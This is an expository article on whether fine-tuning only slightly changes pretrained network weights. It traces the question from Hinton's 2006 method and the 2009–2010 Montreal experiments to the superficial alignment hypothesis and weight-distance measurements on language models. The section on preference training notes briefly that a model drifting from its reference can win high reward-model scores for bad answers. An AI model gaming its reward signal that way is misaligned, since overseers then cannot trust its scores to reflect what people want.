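# Fine-tuning as a small change to pretrained weights: from the 2009 experiments to the superficial alignment hypothesis

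## Pretraining, fine-tuning and three senses of a small change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after pretraining, a first phase of training on data without task labels. Researchers working on image recognition made this two-phase method popular in 2006, and today's large language models are trained with a version of it. The method raises the question of how much fine-tuning changes a network, and how much of what the finished network can do was already there before fine-tuning. At least twice, researchers studying very different networks, with very different evidence, have concluded that fine-tuning changes rather little.

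### Weights, loss and basins

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The digit recognisers of 2006 had one or two million weights, while language models now have billions or trillions. A complete setting of the weights is a point, θ, in a space with one dimension for every weight.

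Training moves that point. A loss function assigns each setting a number, L(θ), which is high when the outputs are bad, for instance when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

∇L is the list of those responses, and the learning rate η scales the step. In practice, each step uses one example or a small batch, and training takes thousands or millions of steps.

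A basin is a region of weight space from which gradient descent on the loss leads to the same minimum. A network that starts in one basin and is trained with small steps will normally finish there, even if a better minimum lies elsewhere.

### The 2006 procedure

Deep networks were hard to train from random weights. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, explained that small initial weights make the gradient shrink at every layer it passes back through, while large ones commit the network to an arbitrary region of weight space, where it may get stuck. The remedy was to train the network without labels first and use the labels later.

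For images of handwritten digits, the procedure starts with one layer of feature detectors, units that switch on or off depending on the pixels. An image drives the detectors, and the same connections, run backwards, then produce a reconstruction of the image from the detectors' states. Each weight changes according to

Δw_ij = ε (⟨s_i s_j⟩_data − ⟨s_i s_j⟩_recon)

The first average is how often pixel i and detector j are on together when real images drive the detectors, the second is the same frequency for the reconstructions, and ε is a learning rate. The weights settle once the two frequencies match. Training uses no labels. Researchers call such a pair of layers a restricted Boltzmann machine.

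The next layer takes the activity of the trained detectors as its data and learns features of features in the same way. Hinton stacked layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 detectors, then added an output layer with one unit for each of the ten digits. He used labelled images only after that, to train the whole network by ordinary gradient descent. The pretrained networks misread about 1.12% of the test images on average, compared with 2.27% for a network of the same design trained from random weights.

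Hinton used a very small learning rate when training on labelled data, to avoid large changes to the pretrained weights. If weights trained this way end up close to where they started, that is partly because the learning rate was chosen to keep them there.

The other part of the explanation was that labels carry much less information than images. A label that picks one digit out of ten carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels in Hinton's training set carry at most about 166,000 bits, for a network with roughly 1.7 million weights. A single image of 784 black-or-white pixels can carry up to 784 bits. Most of what the weights encode must therefore come from the images. *Learning layers of features by stacking RBMs*, in undated course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, concludes that fine-tuning "only modifies the features slightly" to get the boundaries between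 categories right, and does not need to discover new features.

### Training a language model today

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. That token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on post-training, Lambert says models are usually pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

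Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly continues text. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers with a full sentence about Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

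Post-training is all the training that turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response's tokens. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but computed only on the responses.

Preference training comes next. An annotator, human or increasingly another AI, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer wins. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model to maximise

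E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference copy, typically the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the output probabilities of the two have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that drifts too far can collect high scores for bad answers. So this stage, like Hinton's, has a brake built in, though it acts on outputs, where Hinton's acted on weights. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train on the preference pairs directly.

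The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on its code, and rewards the model when the answer is right or the code passes. Developers have been shifting computing power towards this stage. Lambert cites a run on Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion weights, that took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors. Performance was still improving when the team stopped it.

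Many developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter. They freeze a weight matrix W and train only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA they add to W. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of such adapters at less than 1% of a model's parameters.

The old and new training sequences are broadly similar, but the changes between stages differ. Hinton's labelled phase added a new output layer and changed the task from modelling images to naming digits. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model keeps the output layer and continues next-token prediction on a different sort of text. The 2006 procedure had no counterpart to reinforcement learning.

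### An observation and a hypothesis

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) observed in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that the weights of small pretrained image networks looked almost the same after supervised fine-tuning as before. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people.

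Erhan and colleagues looked at pictures of weights, while Zhou and colleagues looked at ratings of answers. Treating their results as the same finding is therefore an interpretation that needs testing.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, come close to drawing the link. They cite the 2010 study for the finding that pretraining's effects persist when labelled data are plentiful, and they set out to test the idea that fine-tuning mostly filters knowledge and skills already present in the pretrained model. But they cite the study only as background and don't argue from image networks to language models.

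Their test is still worth knowing, because it isolates a change in behaviour from the weights that produced it. For each next token, they take the log probability from a large base model and add the difference between a small fine-tuned model and its own small base:

log p(large base) + [log p(small fine-tuned) − log p(small base)]

Once rescaled into probabilities, the sum approximates a large model with small-scale fine-tuning. Across three model families, this combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one. Enlarging only the fine-tuned side mostly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 did the grading in both cases. The result fits the idea that facts come from pretraining, but the formula itself is not evidence for it, because any fine-tuned model can be written as its base plus a difference, even one that has learned a lot of new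 material.

Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the general view that post-training draws out what the base model could already do. Lambert considers it an open question whether large-scale reinforcement learning also creates abilities that the base model could not reach in practice.

### Distance, information and behaviour

"Fine-tuning changes little" can mean a short distance in weights, little added information or a slight change in behaviour. In ordinary software, an edit can be short and take little information to describe, yet change behaviour greatly. Suppose a program of a million characters controls a login page, and one line admits the user if the password entered == the password stored. Changing == to != replaces one character in a million and takes fewer than 30 bits to describe (about 20 for the position and 8 for the new character), but the page then accepts any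 wrong password and rejects the right one.

A large change to the same program's text can also leave its behavior unchanged. Renaming a variable throughout may alter thousands of characters, but the instruction to do it fits on one line, and every login works as before.

For networks, the usual measure of distance is the relative weight change,

‖θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained‖ / ‖θ_pretrained‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If fine-tuning raised every weight by 1% of its value, the result would be 0.01. The measure is easy to compute and easy to over-read. Erhan and colleagues note that many permutations of the same parameters give the same model: if two units in a layer trade places, along with all their connections, the outputs stay identical while the weights may lie far from where they were.

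Information is harder to pin down. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

If a program of a few kilobytes makes a base model good at school mathematics, then most of what the task requires was already in the weights. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest such program in general, so experiments can only give upper bounds by finding programs that work. The definition also only requires reaching a given score, which may take a far shorter program than reproducing everything a particular fine-tuned model does.

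Full fine-tuning may change every weight in a model while adding little information. SmolLM3, one of the models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, has about 3 billion parameters, and their largest fine-tuning dataset is about 30 million bits. Anyone with the base model, the dataset and a short training script can recompute the changes to the weights, so fine-tuning adds at most about a hundredth of a bit of information per parameter.

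Behaviour is what the network does with its inputs, and the size of a change in it depends on which inputs one tries and how one scores the outputs. KL divergence detects small shifts in probability even when every answer stays the same, while a benchmark measures only whether answers are right or wrong. The superficial alignment hypothesis is compatible with a large change on either measure, because an assistant that answers a question and stops behaves very differently from a base model that rambles on, even if both have the same knowledge. The hypothesis is therefore closest to a claim about information, while the observation of 2010 was about distance.

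How much a language model's behaviour changes depends on the direction in which its weights move as well as the distance. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed beyond it. They then searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights the same distances along it. The smallest step they tried ruined every ability tested.

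Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin, but they define it by benchmark scores, not by where gradient descent leads. When they scored the models by likelihood instead of by right and wrong answers, the flat region became a smooth slope. Steps along actual fine-tuning directions did more damage than steps in random directions and less than steps in the worst-case direction, and the amount depended on the training data. A relative weight change of 0.01 could therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on its direction.

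## The 2009–2010 experiments on small pretrained networks

Erhan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Montreal, trained hundreds of small networks to find out why pretraining made deep networks more accurate. The finding that fine-tuning barely changed the weights was a by-product of this work. Their 2009 conference paper, *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, plotted how the networks' outputs changed during training. A longer journal paper, submitted in August 2009 and published in February 2010, included pictures of the weights and reported that they looked the same after millions of supervised updates.

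### Networks, images and training schedules

The networks had between one and five hidden layers, all of the same width. Each hidden unit was a sigmoid unit, which sums its weighted inputs to get x and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This function rises from 0 to 1 and is almost a straight line around x = 0 and nearly flat at both ends.

The group pretrained some networks as stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, Hinton's method, and others as stacks of denoising autoencoders. In a denoising autoencoder, the program blanks out a random share of an image's pixels, and the layer learns weights that restore the full image from the remaining pixels. Each later layer learns the same way from the activity of the layer below. The two methods gave broadly similar results.

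The experiments used three sets of images. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. InfiniteMNIST is a practically endless supply of new digits, made by randomly bending and stretching those in MNIST. Shapeset has 50,000 tiny training images of triangles and squares in varying sizes, orientations and shades of grey.

On MNIST, a pretrained network went through the images 50 times per layer without labels, then 50 times with them. On InfiniteMNIST, it was trained for 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with them, while the networks without pretraining were trained for 10 million updates with labels. Each update used one image. Fine-tuning on InfiniteMNIST had three times as many updates as pretraining, so if it changed the weights little, the reason was not a lack of updates.

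For most comparisons on MNIST, the group tried a grid of settings, such as layer width and learning rates, with ten random seeds, kept the settings that did best on held-out images, and then trained up to 400 more networks that differed only in their seed. Experiments on InfiniteMNIST took too much computation for that, so the group used one seed.

### What pretraining added

With pretraining, the average error on MNIST fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, then rose at five. Without it, the error rose beyond two layers, and the five-layer networks failed to train. As depth increased, the results of networks without pretraining also varied more between random seeds, with more very bad outcomes, whereas the spread among pretrained networks stayed about the same up to four layers.

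Pretraining might help only because it leaves the weights at a better size for supervised training. To test this, Erhan and colleagues made a histogram of the pretrained weights in each layer, drew each starting weight of a new network independently from its layer's histogram, and trained that network with labels. The new network starts with the same mix of large and small weights as a pretrained one, but in random places. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test error on MNIST across seeds.

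| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.77% ± 0.10 |
| Random weights drawn from the pretrained histograms | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.69% ± 0.11 |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41% ± 0.07 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

On 10,000 test images, two-layer networks averaged 177 mistakes when they started from ordinary random weights, 169 from resampled weights and 137 from pretrained ones. Resampling reduced mistakes by 8, compared with 40 for pretraining, and the group did not find the smaller reduction significant. With one layer, resampling increased mistakes. The benefit of pretraining must come mostly from how the weights fit together, which the network learned from unlabelled images.

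### Pictures of the weights

A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so one can draw its weights as a small image, with light pixels for positive weights and dark pixels for negative ones. Units in the second and third layers take their inputs from other units, so a drawing of their weights would be hard to interpret. The group instead started from a random image and adjusted its pixels by gradient ascent until it activated the unit as strongly as possible. Most starting images led to nearly the same result.

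Erhan and colleagues visualized the units of a three-layer pretrained network before and after fine-tuning on InfiniteMNIST. Both times, first-layer units responded to strokes, second-layer units to parts of digits and third-layer units to whole digits. Even after 7.5 million supervised updates, the researchers saw no significant change in the weights, "at least visually", and concluded that the weights had kept their signs. The first layer changed least and the third most. A network trained only with labels developed quite different features, and those in its second and third layers were hard to interpret.

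The claim that fine-tuning left the weights almost where pretraining had put them rests on this evidence, which does not fully support it. Nobody reported the relative change in the weights, which researchers later computed for language models. Small changes are also easy to miss in a picture. In similar drawings by Hinton, white stands for weights of 3 or more and black for −3 or less, so a change of 0.1 shifts a weight's shade by less than 2% of the range. But if a unit's weights from 100 inked pixels all change by 0.1 in the same direction, its total input changes by 10, which can take a sigmoid unit from almost fully off to almost fully on.

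Only the first-layer pictures show weights. The higher-layer pictures show the image that activates each unit most strongly, and that image can stay the same while the unit's response to all other images changes. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that a single image cannot fully represent a higher-layer feature. The pictures also leave out the output layer, which the group added after pretraining, so it had no pretrained weights to keep. The InfiniteMNIST runs used one seed, so the result for 7.5 million updates comes from very few networks, although the group found similar pictures on MNIST and with denoising autoencoders.

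The Montreal evidence is better than Hinton's in one respect, because nobody was deliberately trying to keep the weights from moving, whereas Hinton chose a small learning rate on purpose. The supervised learning rates in the Montreal grid ran from 0.005 to 0.1, ten times the range for pretraining. Gradients differ in size between the two phases, so we cannot tell from the rates alone how far the weights could have moved.

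The network's behaviour could also change greatly when these weights changed only a little. Before fine-tuning, the network had an untrained output layer and could not name digits. Some of the improvement surely came from training that layer, but the slight changes below it seem to have mattered too. Erhan and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Larochelle and others in which supervised fine-tuning significantly reduced errors on several data sets. Hinton says in *What happens during discriminative fine tuning*, a lecture about the Montreal experiments, that the lower-layer weights hardly change, but that these tiny changes make a big difference to classification because they put the boundaries between categories in the right places.

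### Comparing outputs instead of weights

The group compared networks in function space, meaning by their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Subtracting the weights of separately trained networks would not have measured how far apart they were, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. After each stage of training, the group joined a network's ten output probabilities for each of MNIST's 10,000 test images into one list of 100,000 numbers, which served as the network's position.

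They did this for 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without, all with two hidden layers, and used two methods to plot the positions in two dimensions. The first, t-SNE, keeps near neighbours together, but the distances between separate clusters in the plot mean little. The second, Isomap, is designed to preserve the large-scale layout.

On both maps, the two groups of networks started in different regions and stayed separate. Networks within each group moved together at first, but after about seven passes through the data their paths split and stayed apart, especially among the networks without pretraining. This suggests that each network was moving toward a different minimum. On the Isomap plot, the pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more alike during supervised training, while those without pretraining grew further apart.

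Erhan and colleagues also checked whether the networks had reached minima. They took networks with one to three hidden layers, trained on Shapeset, and moved the final weights in seven directions chosen at random from the gradients of individual training steps. In all seven, the loss rose nearly quadratically, as it would around a minimum, and the curves were slightly flatter for pretrained networks. Seven directions are few in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and the group says a definite answer would require much more computation.

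These plots show the networks' behaviour, so they cannot confirm that the weights stayed close to their pretrained values. During fine-tuning, a pretrained network moves a visible distance across the map as its answers go from useless to nearly perfect. The plots do support the claim that the starting point decides where a network ends up. Across 50 random seeds, no network crossed from one region into the other at any point in supervised training.

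### How a network might get stuck

Erhan and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this. Initial weights are small, so the total input to each sigmoid unit is close to zero, where the sigmoid is almost straight. The whole network therefore computes a nearly linear function, and its loss varies smoothly with the weights. At this stage, small differences in the data can still move the weights from one basin to another.

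Training makes the weights larger, which moves the units onto the curved and flat parts of the sigmoid. The network becomes more nonlinear, and the loss surface around it gains peaks, troughs and plateaus. Gradients also weaken, because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at an input of 0 to less than 0.007 at an input of 5. Gradient descent can then no longer easily move the weights far, and the network stays in the basin it has reached. Early examples therefore influence the final weights more than later ones do. If the early examples are unlabelled images, pretraining determines the basin, and supervised training only moves the weights to the bottom of it.

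The group compared the effect of pretraining to early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum so that the network doesn't learn chance patterns in its training set. They argued that both keep the weights near their initial values, early stopping by limiting the number of training steps and pretraining through the shape of the loss surface.

They also wrote the idea down as a prior, that is, a probability distribution over weights that is fixed before supervised training begins. Divide weight space into the basins R₁, R₂ and so on of the supervised loss. Let v_k be the volume of basin R_k, and π_k the probability that pretraining ends inside it. The prior is then

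P_pretrained(θ) = Σ_k 1[θ ∈ R_k] π_k / v_k

where the bracketed term is 1 if θ lies in R_k and 0 otherwise. For a network without pretraining, r_k, the probability that random initial weights fall in the basin, replaces π_k. One can read −log P(θ) as a penalty on the weights.

Suppose there are only two basins, a wide one of volume 9 and a narrow one of volume 1, and that random starting weights land in them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The density, or probability divided by volume, is 0.1 in both basins, so the penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the density, is 2.3 in both. Neither basin has an advantage beyond its size. Suppose then that pretraining ends in the narrow basin 95% of the time. The penalty there falls to about 0.05, while in the wide basin it rises to about 5.2. Within each basin the penalty is constant, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on the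 steps of supervised training. It acts only through the choice of starting point, and only if training never crosses from one basin to another. Erhan and colleagues offered the formula as an illustration, since nobody can calculate the volumes or the probabilities for a real network.

The claim about early examples was easier to test. The group divided a stream of 10 million InfiniteMNIST images into ten blocks of a million. They replaced the first block with ten different random samples, trained a network with each, and measured how much the outputs of the ten finished networks varied on a fixed test set. They then repeated this for each of the other blocks. If the loss surface had only one basin, the early blocks should not have influenced the outputs more than the later ones.

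The early blocks influenced the final outputs more than most later ones. The last block was also influential, because the learning rate was constant and the network had just seen those images. Pretrained networks varied less throughout. They saw their first labelled images a quarter of the way into the stream, and even those affected them less than the first images affected a network trained with labels from the start.

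This fits the proposed mechanism, but the networks had only one hidden layer, and a simpler process would produce much the same pattern. With the loss these networks used, the error signal at the correct output unit is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the correct digit. The signal is therefore about a hundredth as strong when that probability is 99% as when it is near zero. In 2006, Hinton found that most of the computation in fine-tuning went into the almost non-existent gradients of easy images. He sped up training about threefold by using easy images only a tenth as often and multiplying their gradients by ten.

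A pretrained network's weights may stop changing much because the network soon gets nearly every digit right. Most of the 7.5 million updates would then have been tiny, whatever the shape of the loss surface. Early examples would count for more under this explanation too, since they arrive while the errors are still large. The experiments on example order therefore don't show whether the small errors or the shape of the loss surface kept the weights from moving. One test would be to fine-tune the network on a harder task, where large errors remain, and see whether its weights still stay close to their pretrained values.

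### A better region or an easier descent

The group had set out to decide between two explanations for why pretraining helps. The optimisation explanation is that pretraining puts the network where gradient descent can reach a lower training loss. The regularisation explanation is that pretraining restricts the network to solutions that work better on new images, even if they fit the training images less well. The two explanations imply opposite effects on training loss.

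On MNIST, the results favoured the view that pretraining acts as a regulariser. Erhan and colleagues followed 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without, at each of three depths. At the same training loss, the pretrained networks had lower test loss. Only those with one hidden layer also reached a lower training loss than their counterparts without pretraining.

The group varied the width of the layers from 25 to 800 units and found that pretraining helped wide networks and harmed narrow ones, which optimisation does not easily explain. A narrow network can hold only a few features, and the ones that best describe the images may not be the ones that tell digits apart. In that case, restricting the network further through pretraining does more harm than good.

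Erhan's group also repeated an experiment by Bengio and others that had supported the optimisation account. The top hidden layer had only 20 units, and pretrained networks reached lower training and test error than networks without pretraining. However, the original experiment had used early stopping. When Erhan's group trained without it, the pretrained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error.

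The results on InfiniteMNIST were harder to explain as ordinary regularisation. An ordinary regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights, helps less as the amount of data grows, and the group found that the best such penalty on InfiniteMNIST was zero. But the advantage of pretraining did not shrink, even after millions of labelled images. A one-layer pretrained network also did better on its own training images than one without pretraining, which looks like an optimisation effect.

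Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that the contradiction appeared unresolved and proposed the basin mechanism to resolve it. If pretraining fixes the basin and training cannot leave it, then pretraining restricts the solution as a regulariser does, but the restriction persists as the amount of data grows. When the supply of images is practically endless, training loss and test loss are effectively the same, so a basin that is better for new images is also better for the training images. This reconciles the main results, but explaining the lower training loss of pretrained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST required an extra hypothesis, that deeper stacks lose some of the information about the label as it passes up through the layers.

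Both sides of the dispute assume that supervised training begins close to a good solution and has only a short way to go. This shared assumption matters more than the dispute for the question of how much fine-tuning changes. Hinton and colleagues describe supervised training in their slides as a local search from a sensible starting point.

### How little the labels can tell

The basin mechanism is about where gradient descent can go. Hinton's explanation, that labels carry far less information than images, is about how much there is to learn from labels in the first place. The whole MNIST training set makes the difference plain:

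60,000 labels × 3.32 bits ≈ 199,000 bits ≈ 25 kB

60,000 images × 784 pixels × 1 byte ≈ 47 MB

The images take up about 1,900 times as much space as the labels. Their raw size overstates how much information they contain, since the margins are nearly always blank and neighbouring pixels tend to match. But even if compressed a hundredfold, the images would still take up almost 20 times as much space as the labels. This comparison counts the data available to each phase, which is a cruder measure than the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use for language models.

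In *What happens during discriminative fine tuning*, Hinton adds an argument about where labels come from. Someone sees a cow, photographs it and calls the photograph "cow". The image and the label both come from the scene, but the image contains far more information about it. You can usually see from the photograph whether the cow is brown or upside down, how large it is and which way it faces, none of which you can learn from the label. It therefore makes sense to learn how images arise from things in the world before learning the names of those things.

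The argument assumes that labels depend on what is in the picture rather than directly on the pixels. In their slides, Hinton and colleagues give the counterexample of a label that records whether an image has an even number of black pixels. Knowing what is in the picture doesn't help to predict that label. They also raise the objection that many features learned without labels will be useless for any particular task. For example, a feature that tracks an object's position doesn't help to name the object. They answer that the useful features will be much more useful than raw pixels. This assumes that the network has room for both the useful and the useless features, and a lack of room may be why pretraining harmed narrow networks.

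InfiniteMNIST doesn't solve the shortage of labels, because each of its 7.5 million labelled images is a distorted copy of an MNIST digit and keeps the original's label. At 3.32 bits each, 7.5 million independent labels could carry up to 3 MB, but anyone who knows which original each copy came from needs only MNIST's 25 kB of labels.

The limited information in the labels does not limit how far supervised training can move the weights. The networks without pretraining had the same labels, and supervised training built all their features from random weights. The images can shape the features in this phase too, because each supervised update depends on the image as well as the label. Training on the same 25 kilobytes of labels can therefore move the weights a lot or a little, depending on where the network starts. Hinton's argument explains why fine-tuning needs to do little once pretraining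 has found good features, but it doesn't explain why the weights actually stay near their pretrained values. That requires a further explanation, such as a small learning rate, vanishing errors or a basin that is hard to leave.

### Rectified units and better starting weights

Erhan and colleagues warned that the same experiments on other data sets might lead to different conclusions. Their results also turned out to depend on their choice of units. Within two years, some of the same researchers had found ways to train deep networks without pretraining.

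Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, recorded the activity of each layer during supervised training from random weights. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon dropped to almost zero and stayed there until about the hundredth pass through the data. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. This was probably because the random lower layers produced nothing useful at first, so training reduced their influence by pushing the top hidden layer's outputs towards zero. A sigmoid is nearly flat there, so hardly any gradient reaches the layers below. Pretrained networks did not have this problem, because their lower layers were useful from the start.

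The remedy they proposed was to choose the size of the random weights more carefully. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, they drew each weight uniformly from the range

−√6 / √(n_in + n_out) to +√6 / √(n_in + n_out)

so that signals would keep roughly the same strength on their way up through the network and gradients on their way down. They tested this rule on networks of hyperbolic tangent units, which resemble sigmoids but are centred on zero. At the start of training, the variance of the activity fell by about half at each layer under the usual rule and by about a fifth under the new one. Over four layers, that is the difference between keeping 6% of it and keeping 41%.

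*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) replaced the sigmoid with the rectifier, max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so active units do not shrink the gradients that pass through them. Pretraining still helped these networks on MNIST, where the error rate was 1.20% with it and 1.43% without. It made practically no difference on two larger sets of labelled images. The error rate was 32.86% with pretraining and 32.64% without on distorted characters, and 16.46% with and 16.40% without on toys photographed in clutter. Glorot and colleagues concluded that rectifier networks could reach their best performance without pretraining if they had enough labelled data, but that pretraining could still help when there were many more images than labels.

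The same held in speech recognition. On a standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, Hinton and colleagues report an error rate of 20.7% for a pretrained network with eight layers. In *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Tóth reached 20.8% without pretraining, using four or five layers of rectifiers.

One step in the basin mechanism also fails for rectifiers. In the 2010 account, as the weights of a sigmoid network grow, its units become more nonlinear, which roughens the loss surface and closes off other basins. Multiplying a rectifier's total input by ten only multiplies its output by ten, so larger weights do not make the unit more nonlinear. A rectifier network may still get stuck near its starting point, but the 2010 account does not explain why it would.

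Distances in weight space are also harder to interpret in such networks because, as Glorot and colleagues point out, one can rescale the layers against each other without changing what the network computes. For example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten moves the weights a long way but leaves the outputs unchanged.

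## How far post-training moves the weights of language models

Erhan and colleagues never calculated how far fine-tuning moved their networks' weights. For language models, anyone can do this by subtracting the weights before post-training from the weights after it, because many developers publish both. In most of the recent models that researchers have compared, the difference is between about 1% and 16% of the size of the pretrained weights, though in some models it is much larger.

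### Distance and direction

If a network has only two weights, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes them to 3.03 and 4.06, the difference is (0.03, 0.06), which has length √(0.0009 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.067. The original weights have length √(9 + 16) = 5. The relative weight change is therefore 0.067 / 5, or about 1.3%.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two sets of weights and ignores their lengths:

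cos(θ, θ′) = (θ · θ′) / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example it is 0.999997 because both weights grew by similar proportions.

A cosine close to 1 between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights can make the change look smaller than it is. If fine-tuning doesn't change the length of the weight vector, the weights move by √(2(1 − cos)) times that length. A cosine of 0.99 then corresponds to a change of 14%, and a cosine of 0.5 to 100%.

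### Interpolation tests on image networks

Neither number tells us whether two networks lie in the same basin. The usual test is to mix their weights in varying proportions,

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_A + α θ_B

and measure the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises well above its values at the two ends, there is a barrier between the networks. If it does not rise, they probably share a low-loss region, although the test doesn't check where gradient descent would lead from each point.

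Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this test to find out when in training the region where a network's weights end up becomes fixed. They trained an image network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images in different random orders. Then they interpolated between the weights of the finished copies and counted the copies as connected if the error rate along the path rose by less than two percentage points.

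When the copies separated at the very start of training, only the smallest network, a digit recogniser with 266,000 weights, passed. For all the others, the error at points between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Sharing the early part of training prevented this. The first 3% was enough for ResNet-20, a small network for recognising objects, while the much larger ResNet-50 needed the first 20%.

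Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so shorter training alone might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two kinds of network, this time resetting the learning rate to its initial value at the split and training every pair of copies for the full length afterward. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment. In these networks, the weights reached early in training determined which region the copies ended up in, and the length of the remaining training made no difference.

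Fine-tuning starts from weights that are already trained, so one would expect fine-tuned copies to stay connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, confirmed this for a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned it separately on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Two fine-tuning runs on the same data generally had no barrier between them, and some weighted averages of their weights were slightly more accurate than either model. Two runs from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

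On the photographs, the fine-tuned network ended 165 units from the pretrained weights, and two fine-tuned networks ended 193 units apart. Two networks trained from random weights ended 815 units apart. Neyshabur and colleagues give only absolute distances, so we cannot tell how far the network moved relative to the length of the pretrained weights. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) reports that weights stay closer to their pretrained values when the new data resemble the pretraining data.

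Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned network stays in the pretrained network's basin, but their main test interpolated between two fine-tuned networks. A network pretrained on one set of categories has no output layer for another set, so it has no meaningful loss on the new task. A language model keeps its output layer during post-training, so researchers can interpolate between the post-trained model and the base model.

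### Eight base models and their assistants

The broadest comparison is in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026). It covers eight base models from four families and their instruct versions, which their developers post-trained to follow instructions. Most of a language model's weights are in a stack of similar blocks, each containing several weight matrices. Wang calculated the relative change and the cosine for every matrix, then averaged them over each block. The relative changes below are averages over all of a model's blocks.

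| Model | Mean relative change | Cosine similarity of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.990–0.995 |

Post-training changed 337 of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B and all 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two unchanged arrays were small.

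The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact values. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang reports this average as 0.016 for Mistral, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama figure fits the reported cosines better than 0.156 does. With these numbers, Mistral no longer has the smallest change, but all three models are still close to their base.

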